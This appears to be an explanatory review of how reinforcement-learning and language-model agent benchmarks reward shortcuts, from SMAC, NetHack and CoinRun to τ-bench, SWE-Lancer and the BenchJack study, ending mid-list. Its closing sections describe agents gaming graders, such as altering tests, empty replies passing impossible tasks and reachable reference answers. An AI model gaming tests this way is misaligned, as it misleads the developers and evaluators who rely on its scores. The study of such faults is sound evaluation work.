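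Ellis and colleagues also recorded thousands of games played by QMIX teams that won almost every battle. They then trained a new network to predict the value the original team assigned to its actions, which is an estimate of future reward. When they hid every observation from the new network, its error was still only 5–10% of the average value for most of the battle, and peaked at about 15%. This held in scenarios where open-loop policies had failed completely.

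The experiment is better evidence about the battles than about whether the successful teams used their observations. The battles varied so little that a team never had to show it could handle a different one. A skilled team would see nearly the same events every time, so its expectations would be easy to predict from the elapsed time whether or not it used its observations.

In 2019, SMAC's designers tested a simple program that sent the whole team to attack the nearest enemy, then the next nearest. It did badly, which they took as evidence that the scenarios required complex behaviour. The scenarios did require complex sequences of actions, but a sequence needed to work in only one situation. The program could not reveal this problem because it tested only whether a crude tactic was enough.

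### What SMACv2 changed

Ellis and colleagues built a new version of the benchmark, SMACv2, in which no two battles need be alike:

- The units on each side are a random mixture of three types.
- Starting positions are random. In some battles the armies face each other, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents' team.
- Units have their true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, with a minimum attack range, where SMAC had given every unit the same ones.

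The open-loop agents could not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map, including maps where ordinary QMIX and MAPPO teams won often. In the prediction experiment, hiding the observations raised the error by at least 12% of the average value in every SMACv2 scenario tested, compared with at most 7% in SMAC. SMACv2 was also much harder. Even the best algorithms won very few battles when they controlled 20 units against 23.

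Ellis and colleagues thought SMAC also demanded too little teamwork. An agent could see further than it could shoot, so it rarely needed a teammate's knowledge to choose a target. They added an optional challenge in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle. Teams that nearly mastered the same battles with normal vision did poorly under this rule.

Later work suggests that random starts solve only part of the problem. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined 37 cooperative scenarios from several benchmarks, including SMAC and SMACv2 maps in a newer simulator. These scenarios are supposed to require memory because each agent sees only part of the environment. They trained agents with and without memory and found that only 43% of the scenarios required it for high scores. This is a less serious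 flaw than SMAC's, since an agent without memory still responds to what it currently observes. The problem is worse in MaBrax, where several agents share control of one simulated robot. According to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), agents there earned more than trivial rewards with no observations at all, not even the time step.

### NetHack and its score

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. To win, or "ascend", a player must go down through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. A player whose character dies has to start again, and the program generates a new dungeon for every game, so memorising a sequence of moves is useless. NetHack therefore already had the variety that SMAC lacked, but its score was a weakness.

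A winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of steps. An untrained agent will never win by luck, so an agent rewarded only for winning would have no reward to learn from. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the game as a benchmark, therefore recommended the in-game score as the best task for comparing methods. The score goes up when the player kills monsters, finds gold, identifies objects or reaches deeper levels, all of which usually happen on the way to winning. The same paper questioned whether a reward based on score would be enough to train an agent to finish the game. It also reported that agents trained to scout the dungeon, rather than to raise the score, scored lower but got about as deep, so score and depth were already diverging.

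*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a NetHack competition that the NeurIPS machine learning conference hosted in 2021, which drew 631 submissions. The organisers ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median score, then by mean score. Nobody came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

Several entries kept their characters on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are weak. The organisers' plots of the levels reached suggest that two of the leading neural-network entries tried to stay on the first level. Others ended the game on purpose once they had reached a certain score, to save time in the evaluation. But a character who stays near the surface instead of exploring runs out of food. Fainting from hunger was the most common circumstance of death for the winning program, at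 32%.

Ranking by the median encouraged both habits. The competition assigned a random type of character to each game, and some types were much weaker than others. If five games score 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 40,000, the median is 5,000 and the mean is 11,400. If the program instead quits every game at 6,000 points, the median stays at 5,000 while the mean drops to 4,000. An outstanding game with a strong character therefore adds nothing over a good one, so a team gains more by keeping its weak characters alive a little longer.

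Much of the strategy of camping on early levels came from people, although Dharna and colleagues present it as something the agents learned. The top three programs in the competition were hand-written and used no learning. The best entry in the neural-network category trained its network only to fight, and its designers wrote the rules for exploring the dungeon. Because skilled programmers exploited the score deliberately, the competition is good evidence that the score rewarded the wrong thing, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does without hand-written strategy.

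*The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that human players often delay their descent and stay near the surface to strengthen their characters. This can be good preparation if they later descend, but otherwise it doesn't bring them closer to finishing the game.

The scores also show that scoring highly and winning the game were very different goals. The program that won the competition had a median score of about 5,300. Human players average 6.98 million points in the games they win, but a player can win with as few as 12,200, and some experts try to win with as low a score as possible. Hambro and colleagues concluded that future competitions needed a different metric, perhaps one that counts specific achievements.

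### Measuring progress instead of points

*BALROG* (2024), a set of six games for testing language models, introduced a measure of this kind for NetHack, its hardest game. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the NetHack score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the deepest dungeon level reached (1 to 50) and the character's highest experience level (1 to 30). The developers used data to decide how much progress each level represents.

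Because the progress measure records the highest level reached, a program can't raise it just by repeating something it has already done. Killing another hundred jackals on the first floor adds to the in-game score, but changes the progress measure only if the character reaches a new experience level. Gold, which counts toward the in-game score, doesn't affect the progress measure.

The new measure can also mislead, since a program could run downstairs as fast as possible and get credit for depth with a character too weak to survive there, let alone come back with the amulet. Characters can also reach deeper levels by accident. Hambro and colleagues noticed that characters who were supposed to stay on the first level sometimes fell through holes or teleported to deeper ones. These problems distort the score less than camping does, because a player has to go down to win.

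Some researchers now use both measures. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tests agents that write and reuse code. It rewards them with the in-game score but also reports BALROG's measure, because the score does not always reflect progress towards winning. If agents trained this way began to camp, their score would rise while their progress stalled.

When BALROG appeared in 2024, every language model tested was very far from solving NetHack. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets BALROG as an exercise and, as of October 2026, still warns students not to expect their agents to score high on NetHack. Because the warning is about coursework, it doesn't show how well the strongest models play.

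### Learning from recordings with the wrong reward

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Each recording shows what an earlier policy observed, what it did and what reward it received. This is useful where practising the task would be expensive or dangerous, as in medicine. The agent is supposed to use the recorded rewards to work out which actions were good, and so do better than the policy that made the recordings.

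Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents needed the rewards at all. They used D4RL, a standard collection of recordings, and replaced the rewards in three ways:

- Zero: every action earns nothing.
- Random: every action earns a random amount between 0 and 1.
- Negative: every reward changes sign, so that good actions look bad.

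They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, on D4RL and on a set of robot-arm tasks. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot should move forward quickly without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards for this task often did much better than the policy in the recordings, and better than agents that copied it. In a few cases they also beat agents trained on the correct reward.

### Why wrong rewards worked

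This result has two combined causes, the first being that offline algorithms are usually pessimistic. An agent that cannot practise cannot find out what happens in situations missing from its recordings, so the algorithm assumes the worst about them. The agent therefore tries to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct.

The second is that the recordings are biased in a helpful way. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the longer recordings come from robots that stayed up and travelled further. In one of the Hopper datasets, the score is almost proportional to the length of the recording. An agent trained only to stay in situations like those recorded has to keep hopping, because the recordings never show what follows a fall.

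For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward of r per step is worth r / (1 − 0.99) = 100r in total. The algorithm assumes the worst possible reward, here −1, for anything outside the recordings.

| Reward in the recordings | Value of staying up | Assumed value of falling |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −100 |
| Random, 0.5 on average | 50 | −100 |
| Negative, −0.5 on average | −50 | −100 |

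Staying up is the better choice in every row, even when the agent loses half a point for each hop. But this depends on how Li and colleagues prepared the data. When they trained on wrong rewards, they removed the final step from the Hopper and Walker recordings that ended in a fall, so the agents had no record of what a fall leads to. Under the negative reward, an agent that knew a fall would end the episode would have a reason to fall at once, because that would stop the losses.

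Li and colleagues also prove a general version of this result. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as though it were maximising the recorded reward while never leaving the situations in the data. If every policy that stays within those situations is a good one, the recorded reward hardly matters. Recordings of an expert are the clearest example, since a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert.

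### How many datasets the fault affects

Li and colleagues tested 15 D4RL datasets, five for each of three simulated robots. The dataset names describe the policies that produced them, from random movement to expert control, and a "replay" dataset mixes recordings from many policies. Li and colleagues do not give an overall share of affected datasets, but their descriptions allow a rough count. In the table, "yes" means that at least some algorithms did well with wrong rewards, and "no" means that they generally did worse than with the correct reward or, at best, matched the recordings. "Likely" marks datasets that have the helpful bias but no separately described result.

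| Dataset | Hopper | Walker | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | yes | likely | no |
| Medium | yes | yes | no |
| Medium-replay | no | no | no |
| Medium-expert | likely | likely | no |
| Expert | yes | yes | yes |

That makes six of the 15 datasets (40%), or nine (60%) if the likely cases are included. The share also depends on the algorithm. ATAC and PSPI, which have the strongest theoretical guarantee of pessimism, performed best with wrong rewards, while CQL mostly failed on the Walker datasets.

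The failures support the explanation. Half Cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a recording's length is no guide to its quality. With the replay datasets, the agent can stay within the recorded behavior in many ways, some good and some bad, and it needs a correct reward to choose between them. More varied data can therefore make a benchmark a better test of learning from reward, even though it makes the agent's job harder.

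The effect extends beyond walking robots. Li and colleagues made their own recordings for 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm does things like pushing objects and closing drawers. Successful attempts carried a marker that the task was complete, while failed ones ran out of time after 500 steps. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded at least as often as agents that copied the recordings, and clearly more often in a few tasks.

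These scores accurately describe how the robots behave. A Hopper agent with a high score does hop, whatever reward it trained on. But the scores mislead readers about the algorithm, because readers will assume that it learned from the rewards. An algorithm with a strong survival instinct can outrank one that makes better use of rewards, simply because the recordings suit it. Li and colleagues also see a benefit, since an agent that behaves well despite a faulty reward could be useful where good rewards are hard to design.

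They suggest training each algorithm on the wrong rewards as well as the correct one, and propose a formula for how much a dataset helps:

estimated bias = best possible score / (best possible score − worst score from the three wrong rewards)

If the best possible score is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 80, the result is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. If the worst agent gets 20, the result is 1.25. For the expert recordings of Hopper and Walker, the estimate for ATAC was infinite because even its worst agent matched the best possible score.

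### How the faults came to light

All these benchmarks let agents score well by doing something easier than the intended task. Agents could learn a fixed battle in StarCraft instead of adapting to a changing one, fight weak monsters in NetHack instead of working through the whole dungeon, and copy good recordings in offline benchmarks instead of learning from reward. High scores did not reveal any of this. The StarCraft designers had to look at their agents' behaviour to notice that they were leaving the battlefield, because the rewards had risen as hoped. The NetHack organisers examined the finalists' games, up to 12,288 for each team, and counted the levels reached and the causes of death.

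Watching the agents would not have exposed the other two faults, because a team that has memorised a battle looks much like one that is reacting to it, and a robot trained with every reward set to zero hops like one trained on the correct reward. Researchers found these faults by withholding information the agents were supposed to need, the observations in one case and the correct reward in the other. The experiments required only the existing tasks and algorithms, so researchers could have run them as soon as the benchmarks were released, but both came about three years later.

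To address the problem, SMACv2 changed the battles and BALROG changed the measure, while Li and colleagues left D4RL as it was and asked for extra training runs. Their remedy works only if researchers do those runs, because the ordinary D4RL score doesn't show whether the agent used its rewards.

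## Does a high score show that the agent learned the intended skill?

A high score shows that an agent earns reward under the test conditions, but more than one skill may earn the same reward there. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, an agent that looks for the coin and an agent that always runs right get equal scores. Researchers can tell the two apart by moving the coin and testing the agents without retraining them. Many agents with high scores in Procgen and Atari games fail tests of this kind, even when the change makes the game easier for people. An agent may fail because it learned a shortcut or only because the changed game looks unfamiliar, so the failures are hard to interpret.

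### Why new levels do not remove shortcuts

CoinRun is a platform game and one of the 16 games in Procgen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward. As with the other Procgen games, a program generates the levels, and researchers train an agent on some and test it on others.

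Testing an agent on levels it didn't train on exposes memorisation of particular levels, but not a shortcut that works on every level the program can produce, because the same program generates the training and test levels. An agent that runs right and avoids the obstacles collects the coin on all of them, so adding more test levels wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) argues that variety in the training levels may even be a precondition for this kind of failure. An agent that trains on too few levels tends to memorise sequences of actions and fails on other levels. With many levels, it learns to run and dodge well enough to handle new ones, and it can then use those abilities to reach the wrong place.

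### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin in its usual place at the end. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. It also differs from reward hacking, because the reward in CoinRun had no loophole and the agents' scores dropped once the coin moved.

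An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, which makes these failures harder to count. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed the moved coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

Langosco and colleagues published their rates as a graph, but Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and gave exact figures. They tested each policy on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

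| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing two possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

A policy that never looks at the screen (first row) scores only 3.63 percentage points below the trained agent's 59%. Without that comparison, 59% would look like moderate success. The difference is too large to be chance with so many levels, but the trained agent may owe it to dodging obstacles, which lets it survive long enough to bump into more coins. The invisible-coin baseline is a better comparison because it accounts for the agent's skill at dodging. Armstrong and colleagues also watched their agent play, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

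ACE is a proprietary method that Armstrong and colleagues developed to fix the problem. Their agent explored 50 of the changed levels without reward. The software then generated two goals that fitted the training levels, reaching the right-hand end and touching the coin, and a person could pick the correct one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on changed levels, so its 71.70% result measures how well it adapted, not how well the original training generalised.

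A simpler remedy is to move some of the coins during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and that a larger share reduced them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. PPO can evidently learn to look for the coin, but it doesn't need to in the standard game.

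### What the agent learned instead

The agent may have learned to run right, or it may have learned to head for the tall wall at the end. To test which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time.

PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic had learned a different cue. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and they peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. Someone using the critic to explain the agent's behaviour would have guessed that the agent was looking for the wall.

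The same researchers tried three other tasks based on Procgen games. In the first, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a small area around the corner helped only a little, much less than a little variety had helped in CoinRun. The agent still relied on location until the area was quite large.

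The second task replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line. At test time, the maze held a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent could follow either the shape or the colour of its old target. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. This is a failure only if the designers cared about shape. The training reward fitted both goals equally well, so no one could have told from the agent's score which one it had learned.

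In the third task, the agent collects keys to open chests and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key let the agent open more chests. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

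### Finding the rare levels that matter

If only a few training levels distinguish the intended goal from a shortcut, an agent loses little reward by failing those levels. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 mazes and finding it is worth one point. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, and it may stop improving in training before it reaches a perfect score.

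Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, try to solve this by changing which levels the agent practises on. They use a quantity called regret:

regret on a level = best possible reward − the agent's reward

In the example, the mouse has regret of about one on each maze where it misses the cheese, and almost none on the others. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and makes the agent practise them more often, so the ten unusual mazes soon dominate training. The researchers prove that if an agent comes within a small margin of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its average reward is within that same margin of the best possible on any mixture of levels, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level.

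An experiment compared two training approaches in three simple maze games. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. This was true in a game where the cheese was usually in a corner and in a version of keys and chests. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough. Agents with the wrong goal still scored highly on ordinary levels, so their benchmark scores would not have revealed the problem.

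Regret-based training usually needed fewer of these levels. In the corner-cheese game, every version worked when 1% of the levels separated the goals. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%. But it relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible reward for each maze, which isn't possible for most tasks.

Without that program, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward from the highest one the agent has achieved so far. These estimates were misleading in keys and chests, where an agent rarely opens all the chests by luck, and one of the more advanced methods did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also needs a way to reach the revealing levels. Standard CoinRun always puts the coin at the end, so regret-based training would not help there unless someone changed the level generator. The reward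 must also be correct on the rare levels, which is hard to ensure in situations the designers did not foresee.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Atari games do not generate new levels, so researchers have to alter the games to test for shortcuts. The best-known shortcut is in Pong, where the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The height of that paddle is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball.

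*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* explains why it is hard to tell whether an agent has learned the intended skill. Researchers often inspect a network by mapping the parts of the screen that most affect its choice. For a Pong agent, such a map highlights the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that plays properly, but it doesn't show how the agent uses them.

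The researchers therefore changed the game with HackAtari, their software for editing an Atari game's memory while it runs. HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball moves towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so an agent that tracks it should still play well. The table gives the final score difference, which ranges from −21 to 21. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is designed for training on many computers at once.

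| Player | Standard Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| People | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

Four agents went from near-perfect play to heavy defeat when the opponent's paddle froze. IMPALA scored half as much as they did in the standard game, but its score fell little against the frozen paddle, so agents don't always learn the shortcut. Anyone who chose an agent by its standard score would have passed over IMPALA, the only one that played both versions well. The human scores in the table come from ordinary volunteers with about ten minutes of practice. These volunteers played worse than IMPALA in both versions, but they did slightly better against the frozen opponent than against the normal one.

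### Easier games that agents fail

The same paper tested agents on 17 Atari games with 1 to 4 variations each. It lists 32 variations, though it gives the total as 30 in one place. Earlier researchers had usually made games harder, so when an agent failed, it was unclear whether it had relied on a shortcut or the new game was too difficult. Most of HackAtari's variations are meant to make games easier, or at least no harder.

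To check this, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each person practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, so the results are probably based on 128 people, or eight or nine per game.

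The table compares them with IMPALA, which coped best of the agents that learn from the screen image alone. IMPALA's scores are averages over the middle half of its episodes, which limits the effect of unusually good or bad ones.

| Game | Change | IMPALA, before and after | People, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Player's figure becomes a paint roller | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Asterix | Player's figure becomes Obelix | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
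| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Bowling | Only the top two pins are in play | 45 → 62 | 110 → 192 |
| Boxing | Player is red | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stand still | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
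| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong | Opponent freezes | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| River Raid | Player can fire only at unavoidable obstacles | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move by three pixels | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Star Gunner | No mountains | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

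The volunteers' average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 games, and the other agents generally did worse. IMPALA outscored the volunteers in 12 of the original games but in only 5 of the variations.

People also did worse in two of the games, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. In Bank Heist, the extra police cars chase the player constantly, though each robbery earns more, so the variation may not be easier. In Ms. Pac-Man, people lost about 37% of their score and IMPALA about 87%. The researchers suggest that the players were tired, or that they had learned a safe route through the first maze that didn't help in the second, which would also be a shortcut.

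The paper measures the change in performance after subtracting what random play earns:

change = ((new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)) / |old score − old random score|

Bowling is among IMPALA's ten failures even though its score rose from 45 to 62, because random play scores 90 when only the top two pins are in play, so IMPALA did worse than chance. However, the formula doesn't account for changes in how many points each success earns. Random play in Asterix earns 219 points normally and 2,063 as Obelix, which suggests that much of the large rise in scores for both IMPALA and people came from more generous scoring.

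The researchers picked these 15 variations partly because they expected people to do well on them and most agents did badly, so the figure of 10 out of 15 is also not an estimate of how often agents fail on easier games. By the same formula, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 6 of the other 17 variations. Some simplifications helped the agents. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner were held still, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031.

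### JAXtari

HackAtari can change only what a game keeps in its memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by rewriting 45 Atari games from scratch, and checked the new versions against the originals. Researchers can now edit a game's rules directly. For example, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo, even though the ladders' positions are not in the original console's memory. The games also run on graphics processors, which makes training and testing much faster.

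Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of these games, with three training runs per game, and then tested them on modified versions. The agents performed worse under most modifications and rarely improved. In several games, changing how objects looked without changing the rules was enough to make an agent fail. Testing every modification took about two hours on one graphics processor, compared with 180 hours for the main training runs, so computing time is a poor reason to leave such tests out.

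These results extend HackAtari's findings to more kinds of change, but the agents trained for only 10 million steps (40 million frames), a fifth of the usual amount. Sticky actions were also off, which made the training environment easier and may have let some agents depend on exact timing that almost any change to a game's dynamics would disrupt.

Some modifications change the goal of the game, so a low score on them is not evidence that the agent learned a shortcut. For example, one version of Beam Rider, a space shooter, penalises the player for shooting enemies, so an agent that learned to shoot them for points will do badly. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, and recommend reporting the different kinds separately.

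### Shortcut or unfamiliar game?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* argues that an agent with the intended skill should have no trouble with an easier version of its game. If an agent fails the easier version, it must have been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons, and its original score did not measure the skill.

One objection is that nobody trained the agent to handle changes. There is no particular reason to expect a network that has seen only one version of a game to respond sensibly to another, and a change that makes a game easier for people may still produce pictures unlike any the network has seen. People and agents were also tested under different conditions. People bring years of experience with other games and objects, the volunteers got extra practice by playing the original game first, and the study's sample instructions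 for Freeway told them that the cars had stopped. Their scores are still good evidence that most of the variations are not harder.

The results of colour changes support the objection. Making the player red in Boxing cut every screen-based agent's score from between 77 and 99 points to about zero or below. Good boxing tactics don't depend on colour, but an agent can't use them if it can't find itself on the screen. The researchers also trained PPO agents on simplified pictures that show each object as a plain shape, without its colour or the background. The table compares these agents with ordinary PPO agents.

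| Game and change | Ordinary picture | Plain shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player is red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
| River Raid, different colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 |
| Freeway, cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes stand still | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |

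In the first three rows, the plain-shape agents lost almost none of their score. The ordinary agents failed there because they didn't recognise the objects, so their failures are little evidence of whether they had learned to box or to fly. Not every visual change lowered the ordinary agents' scores, though. When the researchers coloured all the bricks in Breakout red, the ordinary PPO agent scored 413, slightly more than before, although the bricks cover far more of the screen than the paddle and ball do.

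The plain-shape agents also failed in the last three rows, so unfamiliar colours can't explain those results. But the situations were still new to these agents. For example, an agent that has only jumped between moving ice floes has never had to decide what to do when they stand still. Other object-based agents had similar trouble with rule changes. The most robust of these, SCoBots, choose actions with decision trees and lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

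Pong gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut. Both PPO agents faced an opponent whose paddle no longer followed the ball, but only the ordinary agent collapsed. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't explain its defeat, but reliance on the opponent's paddle does. The comparison isn't perfect, because the plain-shape agent trained for only 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for the ordinary agent, and may not have trained long enough to learn the same shortcut.

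The way an agent fails is also informative. A confused agent should wander or get stuck, while one that has learned a shortcut should pursue the wrong goal competently. Langosco and colleagues turned this into a calculation for simple grid worlds. They work out how probable a path is if the agent is heading for some square, averaged over all possible target squares. They then work out how probable it is under simple rules that react only to what is directly ahead. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely beforehand, then

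P(has a goal | path) = P(path | goals) / (P(path | goals) + P(path | simple rules))

The result was 0.9999 for paths that led directly to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The researchers constructed these paths to represent the two kinds of failure, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. But the principle applies to the CoinRun agents, which crossed level after level and ran past the coin, too consistently for unfamiliarity to explain. HackAtari's tables give only scores, so for most of its games they can't show whether an agent was confused or competently doing the wrong thing.

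The objection is right that agents fail because their training did not require them to do anything else. The CoinRun agents that saw a few moved coins in training learned to look for them. But a high score still doesn't show that an agent learned the intended skill. A PPO agent that scores 18 in Pong does beat the standard opponent, and a paper that claims only that is correct. DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN went further and described agents that must "generalize past experience to new situations". A score from the game an agent trained on can't support a claim like that.

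A drop in score can also come from the reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo but also earns points for punching monkeys, and HackAtari notes that agents prioritise fighting over the rescue. In a version without monkeys or coconuts, the way to the baby was safe, but the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to zero. The agent may have recognised everything on the screen and still lacked the habit of climbing to the baby, because the original game rewarded fighting so heavily.

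## Are benchmarks for language-model agents any harder to game?

Benchmarks for language-model agents are no harder to game than the older suites, and may be easier. Auditors have shown that an agent could get near-perfect scores on most of the popular ones without solving any tasks. Agents exploit these flaws much less often than they could. Measured rates of exploitation range from zero for some models to more than a quarter of runs for others. These rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what researchers count as an exploit.

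### Test scripts as scores

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands. The model reads a task described in plain language and writes a command, for example to open a file. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

Coding benchmarks grade an agent's work with a test script. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, has 500 problems taken from open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the fix broke nothing else. The agent gets credit only if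 every test passes.

Web and computer-use benchmarks grade in other ways, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, compares the agent's answer with the expected text or uses another language model to judge it. OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, compares the final state of the machine with the correct one.

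A test script, like the score in an Atari game, turns behaviour into a number that researchers can publish and developers can train on. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning on tasks of this form, with a passing test suite as the reward. A passing test suite is only a proxy for a correct repair, as points in CoastRunners were for good racing.

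### Benchmarks that reward doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues drew on their experience with faulty benchmarks to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success only if the agent completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

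The simplest failure was in τ-bench, where agents handle simulated customer requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returns empty replies passes all of these, scoring 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. Its airline score was higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Atari agents that did not serve in Tennis benefited from a similar flaw.

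The 35% score is hard to interpret because the agent could have solved anywhere from none of the possible requests to 56% of them (35 of every 62), depending on how much of the score came from impossible requests. Separate scores for the two groups would show the actual figure.

The table lists the main errors that Zhu and colleagues measured. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web software, and KernelBench tests whether they can write fast code for graphics processors.

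| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can alter the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable AI judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |
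| CVE-Bench | Two faulty checks for a successful attack | 33 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The figures for KernelBench, CVE-Bench and OSWorld come from regrading agents' actual work, while the figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are scores an agent could get by doing nothing or by tampering.

### BenchJack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the search for such faults. They reviewed past incidents of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes:

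- The agent and the grader share a computing environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading.
- The reference answers are somewhere the agent can reach.
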